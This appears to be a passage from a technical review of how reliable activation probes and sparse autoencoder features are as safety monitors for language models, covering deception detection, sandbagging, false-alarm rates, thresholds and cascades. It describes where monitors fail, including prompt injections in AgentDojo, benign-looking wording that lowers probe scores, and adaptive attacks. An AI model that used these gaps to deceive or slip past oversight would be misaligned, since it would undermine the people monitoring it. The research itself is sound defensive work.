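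The target coverage was 90%. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, coverage averaged 90.2% when the threshold was set under the same conditions. It averaged 63.9% with thresholds set under the other 11 combinations of conditions.

Temperature can do this. Suppose there are two options and the correct one scores 2 points lower than the other. Its probability is 0.27 at a temperature of 2, but 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. If we accept every answer with a probability above 0.2, we include the correct option in the first case but not the second. Doula and Mühlhäuser propose calibrating separately for each setting and using the largest threshold. This keeps coverage at 90% or more in every tested setting, but produces larger sets of answers.

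These figures don't carry over directly to probes. Temperature is applied after the activations are computed, so it can't change what a probe reads at the end of a prompt. The number format and the batch size (the number of texts processed together) can change it, because both can affect how the computer rounds the results of its arithmetic. Batch size does this by changing the order in which numbers are added.

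In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe under one combination of batch size and number format and tested it under the others. At the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts flipped. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts.

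Probes that read generated text were less stable, mostly because the text itself differed between runs. At the 20th generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, although accuracy changed by only 0.31 points because most of the changes cancelled out. Only 0.15% of verdicts flipped where the two runs had produced the same tokens, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed. When two words are nearly tied, rounding sometimes changes which one ranks highest, and the model then continues with different text. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing only the batch size gave a quarter of the texts different tokens by the 20th token.

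In the comparisons that also changed the graphics processor, accuracy at the end of the prompt changed by at most 0.38 points, but the number format changed too, so the study can't isolate the effect of the hardware. Nearest-neighbour methods are more sensitive to such changes than linear probes. In bfloat16, the sets of ten nearest neighbours from two runs overlapped by 0.95 at the end of the prompt, where 1 means identical sets.

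Khatri tested only two fairly easy tasks, small batches and models without compressed weights. He expects safety probes to be more sensitive because their cases are harder to separate. Rounding errors also have no systematic direction, whereas activations can be shaped deliberately to mislead a probe. Even using a probe's score as a training target can make the model worse. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) added a nearly perfect correctness probe to a model's training reward, and the model's performance collapsed.

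### Which examples and directions to train on

Researchers have tested changing what deception probes learn so that they fail less often on new kinds of deception, instead of flagging unfamiliar inputs one by one.

Much of the training data for these probes is off-policy, meaning that the model under study didn't write the replies. For example, researchers insert statements after honest and dishonest system prompts, which lets them control exactly what differs between the two classes. But a deployed monitor has to judge on-policy replies, which the model writes itself, and their activations may differ from those of inserted text.

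*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trains probes for Gemma 2 9B on inserted replies and tests them on the model's own replies in ten deception datasets. The probe with the standard pair of prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The scenarios and kinds of deception also changed, so the difference does not show how much training on inserted replies lowers AUROC. Probes trained within a dataset may also rely on cues found only in that dataset.

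To see which training choices matter most, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, factual statements, layers and token positions. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while each of the other three explained at most 2.7%. When they repeated the analysis with Llama 3.3 70B, prompts explained 71.0%. All of these probes were trained on inserted replies, so the analysis doesn't show how much training on the model's own replies would help.

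The researchers then looked for better prompts. Some of those they tried described particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure, and others rephrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The single probe that did best on a validation set raised the average AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Picking the best deception-specific probe separately for each dataset raised it by 0.108 over the same baseline, to 0.797.

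The larger gain is an upper bound, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score on that dataset. Some of the improvement would come from luck, since there were 23 pairs of prompts to choose from. The gains also varied widely. On questions from the MASK benchmark where the model knew the facts, a probe trained on lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In a game where the model was explicitly told to lie, AUROC rose only from 0.984 to 0.985. The paper reports that targeted probes often beat the standard one on synthetic data when the kind of deception was known in advance. An organization concerned about a specific kind of deception could therefore benefit from a matched probe, but it would still need to guard against other kinds.

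In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) kept the training examples the same and changed which directions the probe could use. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive role-play and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

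The activations contained the information needed to do better. The researchers reduced each activation to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most. Probes trained on each new dataset using only these directions scored between 0.869 and 0.950. The ordinary probe was therefore relying on directions that separated honest from deceptive role-play but didn't work on the new datasets.

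They first used labels from the new datasets to search for better directions. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever direction most improved a role-play probe's AUROC on the new data. On average, 8 to 15 directions were enough to raise AUROC to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. A probe trained on role-play can therefore transfer well, but choosing its directions this way requires labels that a deployed monitor would lack.

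The researchers then tried to choose directions without those labels. For each direction, they gave a language model the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and asked it to describe how the two groups differed and rate how well that difference would carry over to other situations. They kept the 19 directions that got the top observed rating in two separate runs. A probe limited to those directions scored 0.881 on the reports, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-guided search. A probe limited to the 19 directions with the most variance did much worse, so the improvement didn't come just from using fewer directions.

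On sandbagging, the same selection raised AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The study used one model and one training dataset, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. One couldn't have predicted this difference from the language model's ratings, because it gave each direction a single rating for all new situations. Only testing on labelled examples of sandbagging showed that the chosen directions worked poorly there.

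## When is a probe's score good enough to raise an alarm?

Researchers usually test probes on data in which about half the cases are harmful, such as equal numbers of honest and deceptive replies. In real use, harmful cases may be far rarer, perhaps one in a thousand. Scores that were well calibrated on the test data then greatly overstate the probability that a case is harmful, and a monitor that relies on them can raise many more false alarms than real ones.

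### Correcting for a rare target

Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless inputs. Of the 200 inputs that score 0.95, 190 are harmful and 10 are harmless. In deployment, the probe reads a million inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. If both kinds of input score as they did in the test, 190 harmful inputs and 9,990 harmless ones will score 0.95. Only 1.9% of the inputs with this score are then harmful.

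Bayes' rule gives the same correction for any score. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p):

odds given the score = likelihood ratio × odds before seeing the score

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often harmful inputs get that score than harmless ones. On balanced data, the odds that an input is harmful are 1 before seeing the score, so a calibrated score of 0.95 has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, the odds beforehand are 1/999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 19/999, or 0.019, which is a probability of 1.9%.

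| Score on balanced data | If 1 input in 100 is harmful | If 1 input in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The correction subtracts the same amount from the total behind every score (6.9 for a target of one in 1,000), so it only changes the constant B in Platt scaling. It needs no labels from the new setting, but it needs an estimate of how common the target is. Nobody knows how common deception by language models is. If the true rate were one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000, the 1.9% would become 0.19%.

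It also assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that harmful and harmless inputs each score as they did in the test. Test sets often break this assumption. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to flag conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They labelled their test data with GPT-4o, removed the conversations it rated as ambiguous, and balanced the rest. Ordinary traffic includes ambiguous conversations, so a likelihood ratio measured on the cleaned data is probably too high.

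A 1.9% chance of harm rarely justifies blocking a user, but it can justify a closer look. About one in 53 inputs with this score is harmful, so checking them all is worthwhile if catching one harmful input is worth more than the effort of 53 checks.

### High AUROC, few detections

A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The best probes that McKenzie and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets unlike their training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model used as a monitor detected 55%.

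If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, this probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 999 false ones in 100,000 conversations. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

AUROC can be high even when the detection rate is low, because it averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, while the threshold for an alarm with few false positives depends only on the highest-scoring harmless cases. A probe that ranks 90% of harmful inputs above every harmless one, and the other 10% below every harmless one, has an AUROC of 0.9 and can detect 90% of harmful inputs without any false alarms. Another probe might rank every harmful input above 90% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 10%. It would also have an AUROC of 0.9, but it would detect no harmful inputs at a false-positive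 rate of 5%.

### One task, many readings

An AI agent, meaning a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. A probe might read the activations before every action, and one alarm may be enough to stop the task or call in a person. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out what this does to the false-positive rate. If each reading of a harmless task raises an alarm with probability p, and the readings are independent, then n readings raise at least one alarm with probability

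1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 5% false-positive rate per reading becomes 23% per task with five readings, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Keeping the per-task rate at 5% over ten readings would require about 0.5% per reading.

Readings of the same task are seldom independent. If the ten readings always raise an alarm together, the rate per task stays at 5%, and if no two of them ever do, it reaches 50%. The rate per reading therefore isn't enough to work out the rate per task, however many readings have been tested. The remedy is to decide what counts as one case, find the highest score in each harmless case, and set the threshold from those scores.

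### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Suppose an operator accepts alarms on at most 5% of harmless tasks. The obvious method, setting the threshold where 5% of a sample of harmless tasks exceed it, gives a roughly even chance that the true false-positive rate is above 5%, because the sample's cut-off falls too low about as often as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times with about 500 harmless cases each time, and the true rate was below 5% in only about half of the runs.

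A certified threshold keeps within the budget with a stated confidence. The strictest one that a sample allows is its highest harmless score, with alarms only for scores above it. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless tasks exceed. The threshold is too low only if all n tasks in the sample score below t, and since each does so with probability 0.95, this happens with probability 0.95ⁿ. For a budget α and an accepted risk δ of breaking it, we need (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

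n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 this gives 58.4, so certifying a 5% budget with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks. A 10% budget takes 29, a 1% budget takes 299 and a 0.1% budget takes 2,995.

The minimum sample gives a very high threshold. On average, only one new harmless task in 60 scores above the highest of 59, so the monitor raises false alarms at about a third of the allowed 5% rate and misses harmful tasks that a lower threshold would have caught. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. The r-th highest of n scores is too low only if fewer than r of them exceed t. For the second-highest of 100, the chance of this is 3.7%, which combines the chance that none exceed t (0.6%) and the chance that exactly one does (3.1%). This is within the accepted 5% risk, but using the third-highest would exceed it.

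The certificate covers false alarms only, so a monitor can have one and detect nothing. It also requires independent tasks drawn from the same population as those in use. Ten attempts at one task count as a single case. (It is stronger than the conformal guarantee of the previous section, which holds on average over possible calibration sets, whereas this one holds for at least 95% of them.)

### Four monitors tested as alarms

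Gao applied these rules to monitors in four settings. Gao set each monitor's threshold on separate harmless cases, for budgets of 5% and 10%, before scoring the monitor on the test cases.

Two of the settings used existing datasets. One was the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, where each input is a case. In the other, which Gao calls LASR, the task is to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, and the probe reads the model's activations before the model starts to reply. In both settings, the best monitor combined a probe with a classifier that used only the text.

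The other two settings used agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instruction in the result of a tool call, such as a retrieved message. The probe read the activations at the agent's next step and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and used the highest score of the ten. In ST-WebAgentBench, the agent worked in a web application for managing customer records, and the probe predicted before each browser action whether the task would fail. Each case was a template from which the benchmark generates related tasks.

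| Setting and monitor | Harmless cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% budget: detected / false alarms | 10% budget: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, probe and text | 69 | 0.957 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Refusals, probe and text | 372 | 0.935 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, probe on last token | 100 | 0.803 | 5% / 0% | 53% / 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, probe on average of tokens | 100 | 0.922 per attempt | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
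| Web agent, probe | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

None of the monitors reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had set as the minimum for both budgets. That minimum is arbitrary, but the table is still useful because the monitors fell short for different reasons, which need different remedies.

The web-agent monitor had only 23 harmless templates for calibration, too few to certify a threshold for either budget, so it abstains and never raises an alarm. Counting this as a false-positive rate of zero would make it look like the safest of the four monitors. Calibrating on more harmless templates would show whether a usable threshold exists.

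The small number of calibration cases also explains part of the result for high-stakes inputs. With only 69 harmless cases, the threshold for a 5% false-positive limit had to be the highest harmless score. At that threshold, the monitor detected 64% of harmful inputs with an actual false-positive rate of only 0.7%. Gao attributes the result to overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless inputs, but at the looser 10% threshold the monitor detected 74% with a false-positive rate of only 2.3%. A larger calibration set would probably raise the detection rate at the 5% limit.

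For refusals, the calibration set was large enough, but the highest scores were poorly separated. Gao also tried uncertified thresholds, which have no safety margin. For the probe alone, the 5% threshold raised detection only from 72% to 75%. The 10% threshold reached 81%, but its false-positive rate was 11.4%, over the budget. More harmless cases can't fix this, because too many requests that the model will refuse score about the same as requests it will answer.

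Training a probe specifically for low false-positive rates may make it a better alarm. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where the false-positive rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for a 5% limit failed, with detection falling from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results by then, so the gain needs confirming on new data. Still, the test shows that selecting probes by AUROC can rule out one that detects more at the chosen limit.

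On AgentDojo, the 10% false-alarm budget was exceeded because the test cases differed from the calibration cases. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, so we would expect about four alarms among the 75 harmless test cases. There were 14, or 18.7%. If both sets came from the same population, the probability of 14 or more alarms would be 0.17%. The certificate was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the population the calibration cases came from. Adding more cases from that population would only have made the threshold more precise for that population.

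In the audit, the main probe had an AUROC of 0.803 on whole AgentDojo cases but caught only 2 of the 38 harmful ones at the 5% budget. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught none, but its two results are harder to compare. Its AUROC was calculated from the scores of individual attempts, while its detection rate was based on the highest score in each case, which is a harder test.

The false alarms on AgentDojo are also unusual. The agent behaves differently from one attempt to the next, so a case can contain both safe and unsafe attempts. Gao counts such a case as both harmless and harmful, and 31 of the 75 harmless cases were of this kind. An alarm on a safe attempt counts as false even if the agent obeyed the attacker on another attempt at the same case, though an operator might well want that alarm.

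Results also changed with the number of attempts per case. At the 5% budget, a monitor that used only the text detected 36% of harmful cases with one attempt and 5% with ten. At the 10% budget, its false-positive rate was 9% with one attempt and 20% with ten. The two sets of cases were different, the thresholds were newly fitted, and only 14 cases in the one-attempt set were harmful. Still, a false-positive rate measured on ten attempts can't be carried over to an agent that gets only one.

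### What the audit can support

A probe's activations come entirely from the text the model has read, so in principle a perfect reader of that text could predict anything the probe can. Gao therefore compares each probe with a text-based monitor that is given the text the model had read by that point. Adding the probe raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% for refusals, but did not improve it on AgentDojo. The largest gain, on high-stakes inputs, was over the weakest text monitor, which used only words. The other text monitors also used forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter language model.

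We can't estimate how often probes fail as alarms from this audit. The four settings are not a random sample of tasks, and Gao had seen earlier results for high-stakes inputs and refusals before finalizing the analysis. The two agent tests were planned in advance but are small. AgentDojo yielded 38 of the required 40 harmful cases, and the web-agent test had 28 of the required 29 harmless templates. Both tests used activations from one layer of one small model, and AgentDojo used a single kind of attack.

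Gao is also the study's only author. The accompanying check recomputes the published figures from saved scores without rerunning the agents or refitting the probes, so it wouldn't reveal an error made before the scores were saved. The arithmetic of repeated readings and sample sizes doesn't depend on whether those scores are correct.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A monitor that can't raise reliable alarms on its own can still select inputs for a check that takes more computation. In a cascade, a probe scores every input and passes some to a language model, which classifies the text and determines the final result. A false positive from the probe then uses some extra computation but needn't affect a user.

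Suppose one input in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe passes 95% of the harmful inputs and 5% of the harmless ones to a language model, which therefore reads about 5% of all inputs. The language model flags 90% of the harmful inputs it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratios are 95/5 = 19 for the probe and 90/1 = 90 for the language model. If the two systems make mistakes independently, the odds that an alarm is correct are 19 × 90/999 = 1.7, a probability of 63%. If the probe raised the alarm alone, only 1.9% of alarms would be correct. The two systems probably share some mistakes, since a legitimate question about hacking can trigger both, so the real figure is probably lower than 63%.

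McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade that sends the inputs with probe scores closest to the median to a second model, then averages the two scores. They used the median because their probes were not well calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't mark the point of greatest uncertainty. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second model, the cascade matched that model's performance while using it on 40% of inputs. The cascade did not beat their strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

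Using the median score makes sense on the test sets because half the inputs are high-stakes, so the median falls near the boundary between the classes. If only one input in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median score would belong to an ordinary, harmless input, and the cascade would use its budget to check inputs that didn't need it. A monitor for a rare target has to set its uncertain range at much higher scores.

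### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also built a cascade with two adjustable thresholds. The company has since used their findings in probes that monitor the publicly available Gemini.

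They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, without converting scores to probabilities. The false-positive rate on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as the share of attacks missed. How much worse this makes a missed attack than a false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the weights would be right for someone who considers a missed attack about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If attacks were rarer, the same weights would imply an even higher ratio.

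The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and raised alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short requests. Even with these good error rates, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct if one request in 1,000 were an attack.

### One harmful request in a million tokens

Probes trained on short prompts can also fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues tested such probes on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, which they made by combining a short request with large amounts of open-source code. The simplest probe averages a linear score over all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they raise the average by only about 0.001. This probe missed 99% of long attacks. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 88%.

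One alternative, which they call MultiMax, has several sets of weights, or heads. Each head scores every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each. However much harmless text surrounds an attack, it can't lower these maxima. But it can raise them, for the same reason that repeated readings of a harmless task produce more false alarms. The results range from excellent to useless:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
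|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten tokens (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of an isolated odd token, while a harmful sentence still stands out from the code around it. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The long prompts were artificial, with the harmful request inserted whole. An attack spread over a long conversation might not produce a high score in any ten-token window.

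Even with the length problem solved, the probe was still unreliable on some other inputs. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%. But it missed only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to get past a model's safeguards, while Flash missed 8.7%. It also raised fewer false alarms than Flash on legitimate questions about cybersecurity (6.7% against 14.1%).

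### What the Gemini cascade achieves

These differences make a cascade worthwhile. The probe classifies a request as harmless if it scores below a lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above an upper one. Only requests in between go to the language model. The two thresholds needn't be equally far from the score at which the probe would otherwise raise an alarm.

Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds by starting with the language model deciding every case, then handing cases to the probe from both ends of the ranking. At each step, they choose the end where the handover adds the least error per language model call saved. Sometimes a handover reduces the error because the probe is right about a request that the language model gets wrong.

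The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash used Flash on fewer than 10% of inputs (the paper gives both 8% and about 3%). It had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade missed fewer attacks than Flash alone, but the figure they cite for this plots the weighted error, which combines missed attacks with false alarms.

The evidence for the savings is much stronger than the evidence for greater accuracy. Most of the confidence intervals in the comparison overlap, as the researchers acknowledge, and they chose the best operating points by trying different thresholds on the test data. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one parameter. But when two systems are this close, even a small advantage from choosing on the test data could determine which one scores higher.

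A cascade also helps only with inputs that the probe passes on to the language model. If an attacker finds wording that the probe confidently scores as harmless, the language model never checks it. McKenzie and colleagues found that a harmful request got a lower score when it came after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. Their probe also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

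An operator could try to limit these losses by certifying the lower threshold in the same way as the upper one. It would take at least 59 independent attacks to show with 95% confidence that the probe dismisses at most 5% of attacks. The validation data for Gemini contained 483 short attacks, which is plenty, but the certificate would cover only attacks drawn from the same population. Attackers can change their methods once they learn what gets through, and Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks.

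## When can the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature be trusted?

The developers of a probe decide what it should detect before they train it, and their labels let them count its mistakes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, and people name the features afterwards. Suppose a feature is named "deception". If it is active on a model's reply, a reader will probably infer that the reply is deceptive. If it is inactive, the reader may infer that the reply is honest. These inferences depend on different properties of the feature, and a feature can have one property without the other.

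Suppose people have checked 10,000 replies and found that 500 are deceptive. The feature is active on 200 replies, and 180 of those are deceptive. Its precision, the share of active cases that contain the concept, is 90%. Its sensitivity, or detection rate, is 180 out of 500, or 36%. The probability that a reply is deceptive rises from 5% to 90% when the feature is active, but falls only to 3.3% when it is inactive, because 320 of the 9,800 replies without activation are deceptive. The feature is therefore useful for finding examples of deception, but its inactivity is very weak evidence that a reply is not deceptive.

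The label can be wrong even when the precision is high. If the feature actually responds to apologies, and most of the apologies in these replies are deceptive, its precision will drop sharply on replies where the apologies are sincere.

### How a feature gets its label

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard way of labelling features. Software runs a large amount of text through the model and collects passages that activate the feature, usually those that activate it most strongly. A language model writes a description of what these passages share. Another language model then uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on new passages, and its success determines the label's score.

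*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scored the labels of SAEs with about 32,000 features in this way, using 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each label. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

Even a high score is weak evidence of sensitivity. The feature fired on every active passage in the test, so a deceptive reply that it missed can only appear among the inactive passages, where such replies are rare. In the invented example, the label "deception" fits about 90 of every 100 active replies and also fits about 3 of every 100 inactive ones. It would score 0.93, although the feature misses 64% of the deceptive replies.

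A label written from a feature's strongest activations also may not cover what the feature responds to more weakly. For example, a feature may have values around 7 on passages about deception and around 0.5 on something unrelated, and a label writer who sees only the strongest examples won't know about the weaker ones.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, also tested labels in the opposite direction, by having a language model write new text from the label and checking whether the feature was active on it. They sampled only ten features per layer, from four layers in each of three models. Labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic labels, averaged 0.64 for predicting activity but only 0.30 for producing text that activated the feature. Han and colleagues then built a system that writes several candidate labels, tests each on new text and revises it, which raised the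 averages to 0.71 and 0.59. Some of the gain in the second score is to be expected, because the system revises its labels using much the same test.

Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature was active on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". The label could be called too broad, or the feature too narrow. Rewriting the label fixes the description, but it doesn't help someone who wanted a detector for negative contractions.

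Some feature labels are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that recognized Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

A good label score also doesn't show that the language model learned the concept. Heap and colleagues found that, in several settings, SAEs for models with random weights got about the same average scores as SAEs for trained models, according to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026).

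### Turning an activation value into a probability

To turn a feature's value into a probability with labelled data, one first has to decide what counts as a reading, because a feature has a separate value at every token. A simple choice is the highest value in the reply. The next step is to count how often deception is present at each level:

| Highest value in the reply | Replies | Deceptive | Share deceptive |
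|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,800 | 320 | 3.3% |
| Above 0, up to 3 | 80 | 62 | 78% |
| Above 3 | 120 | 118 | 98% |

With more labels, Platt scaling or isotonic regression could replace the two upper groups with a curve. The replies on which the feature is inactive should remain a separate group, because they all have the same value and no rescaling can separate the 320 deceptive ones from the rest. This is why the feature's AUROC is only 0.68 despite its 90% precision.

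The shares also depend on how common deception is, just as a probe's scores do. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive instead of one in 20, the 98% would fall to 53% and the 78% to 6%, by Bayes' rule. The 53% is very uncertain because it depends on how often honest replies have values above 3, and only two did here.

### Similar texts that a feature misses

Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it.

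Tian and colleagues applied this to an SAE with about a million features for the model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of these were active on at most a fifth. On these figures, only a small minority of interpretable features have poor sensitivity, although Tian and colleagues conclude that many do.

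The true share could well be higher, because the researchers had to leave out 79% of the features they sampled. Some were active too rarely to provide 15 passages in two million tokens of text, and others often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the passages that had activated them. A feature for something as unusual as deception could easily be among those left out.

Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, annotators took 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature and compared them with the feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated the feature, so poor imitations can't explain most of the failures.

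The test compares a feature with its own examples, not its label. A feature labelled "harmful requests" whose examples are all about explosives could have perfect sensitivity in this test and still miss every request about poison. So the figures probably overstate how reliably features detect what their labels describe.

Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of this gap. A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. It was not active on the French phrase at all. The feature detects an English expression, although its label suggests a more general concept.

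### Features near the cut-off

A TopK SAE keeps only the K highest-scoring features on each input, so a feature can also be inactive because others scored higher. With K = 3 and scores of 5.10, 4.00, 2.02 and 2.00, the third feature is active and the fourth is not. If rewording the input lowers the third score by 0.03 and leaves the others unchanged, the fourth feature becomes active instead of the third.

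Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens by training TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and comparing the features active on a text with those active on a paraphrase of it. Features that were active on at least half of all inputs almost always stayed active on the paraphrase. Rare features (active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) stayed active 65% of the time in a small SAE with K = 32 and 58% of the time in a larger one with K = 128. Some of these changes may be correct, since a feature that responds to a particular word should be inactive when the paraphrase removes that word.

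The researchers varied K and the number of features separately. Raising K from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while the SAE's approximation of the activations became more accurate. Quadrupling the number of features hardly changed their sensitivity. With a larger K, the scores around the cut-off are closer together, so a small change is more likely to reorder them.

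A feature's margin, meaning how far its score is above the cut-off, therefore helps predict whether it will stay active when the text is paraphrased. Among the features closest to the cut-off, 94% became inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. One feature with a margin of 0.022 ranked last of the 128 allowed, and it fell to 155th after a paraphrase with the same meaning. Anyone who runs a TopK SAE can compute the margin without labels, so it could be used to flag features that are barely active.

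Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem during training. Their method compares each feature that is active on the original text with the features just below the cut-off on the paraphrase. It adds a penalty if the active feature's score on the paraphrase is not clearly higher than theirs:

penalty = λ · max(0, γ − (a − B))

Here a is the feature's score on the paraphrase, B is a kind of average of the scores just below the cut-off, γ is the required lead and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On texts that the researchers had not used to choose the method or its settings, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely affected the accuracy of the SAE's approximation. A more direct remedy, penalizing any small gap at the cut-off, lowered sensitivity and quadrupled the approximation error.

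The repaired features still miss 44% of paraphrases, and the repair doesn't carry over well to other models. It raised sensitivity by 1.7 percentage points on a small Qwen model and lowered it by 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B, which is within the noise. The study measured sensitivity on the average of a text's token activations, but people usually read features one token at a time, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary use.

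The two studies of sensitivity disagree about what lowers it. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features, falling from about 0.93 with 65,000 features to about 0.86 with a million, and higher when more features were active at once. Huang and colleagues found that the number of features had almost no effect and that having more active at once (a larger K) lowered sensitivity. The type of SAE can't fully explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues saw the same general trends across seven types. They also tested much larger SAEs, left out the rarest features and used new passages instead of paraphrases, which may contribute to the disagreement. Until someone varies these one at a time, neither study's findings are a safe guide to choosing an SAE.

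### Absorption

A feature can also systematically miss some cases because a more specific feature activates instead. This is called feature absorption. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a feature for words that start with the letter L may not activate on "lion" if the SAE also has a feature for that word.

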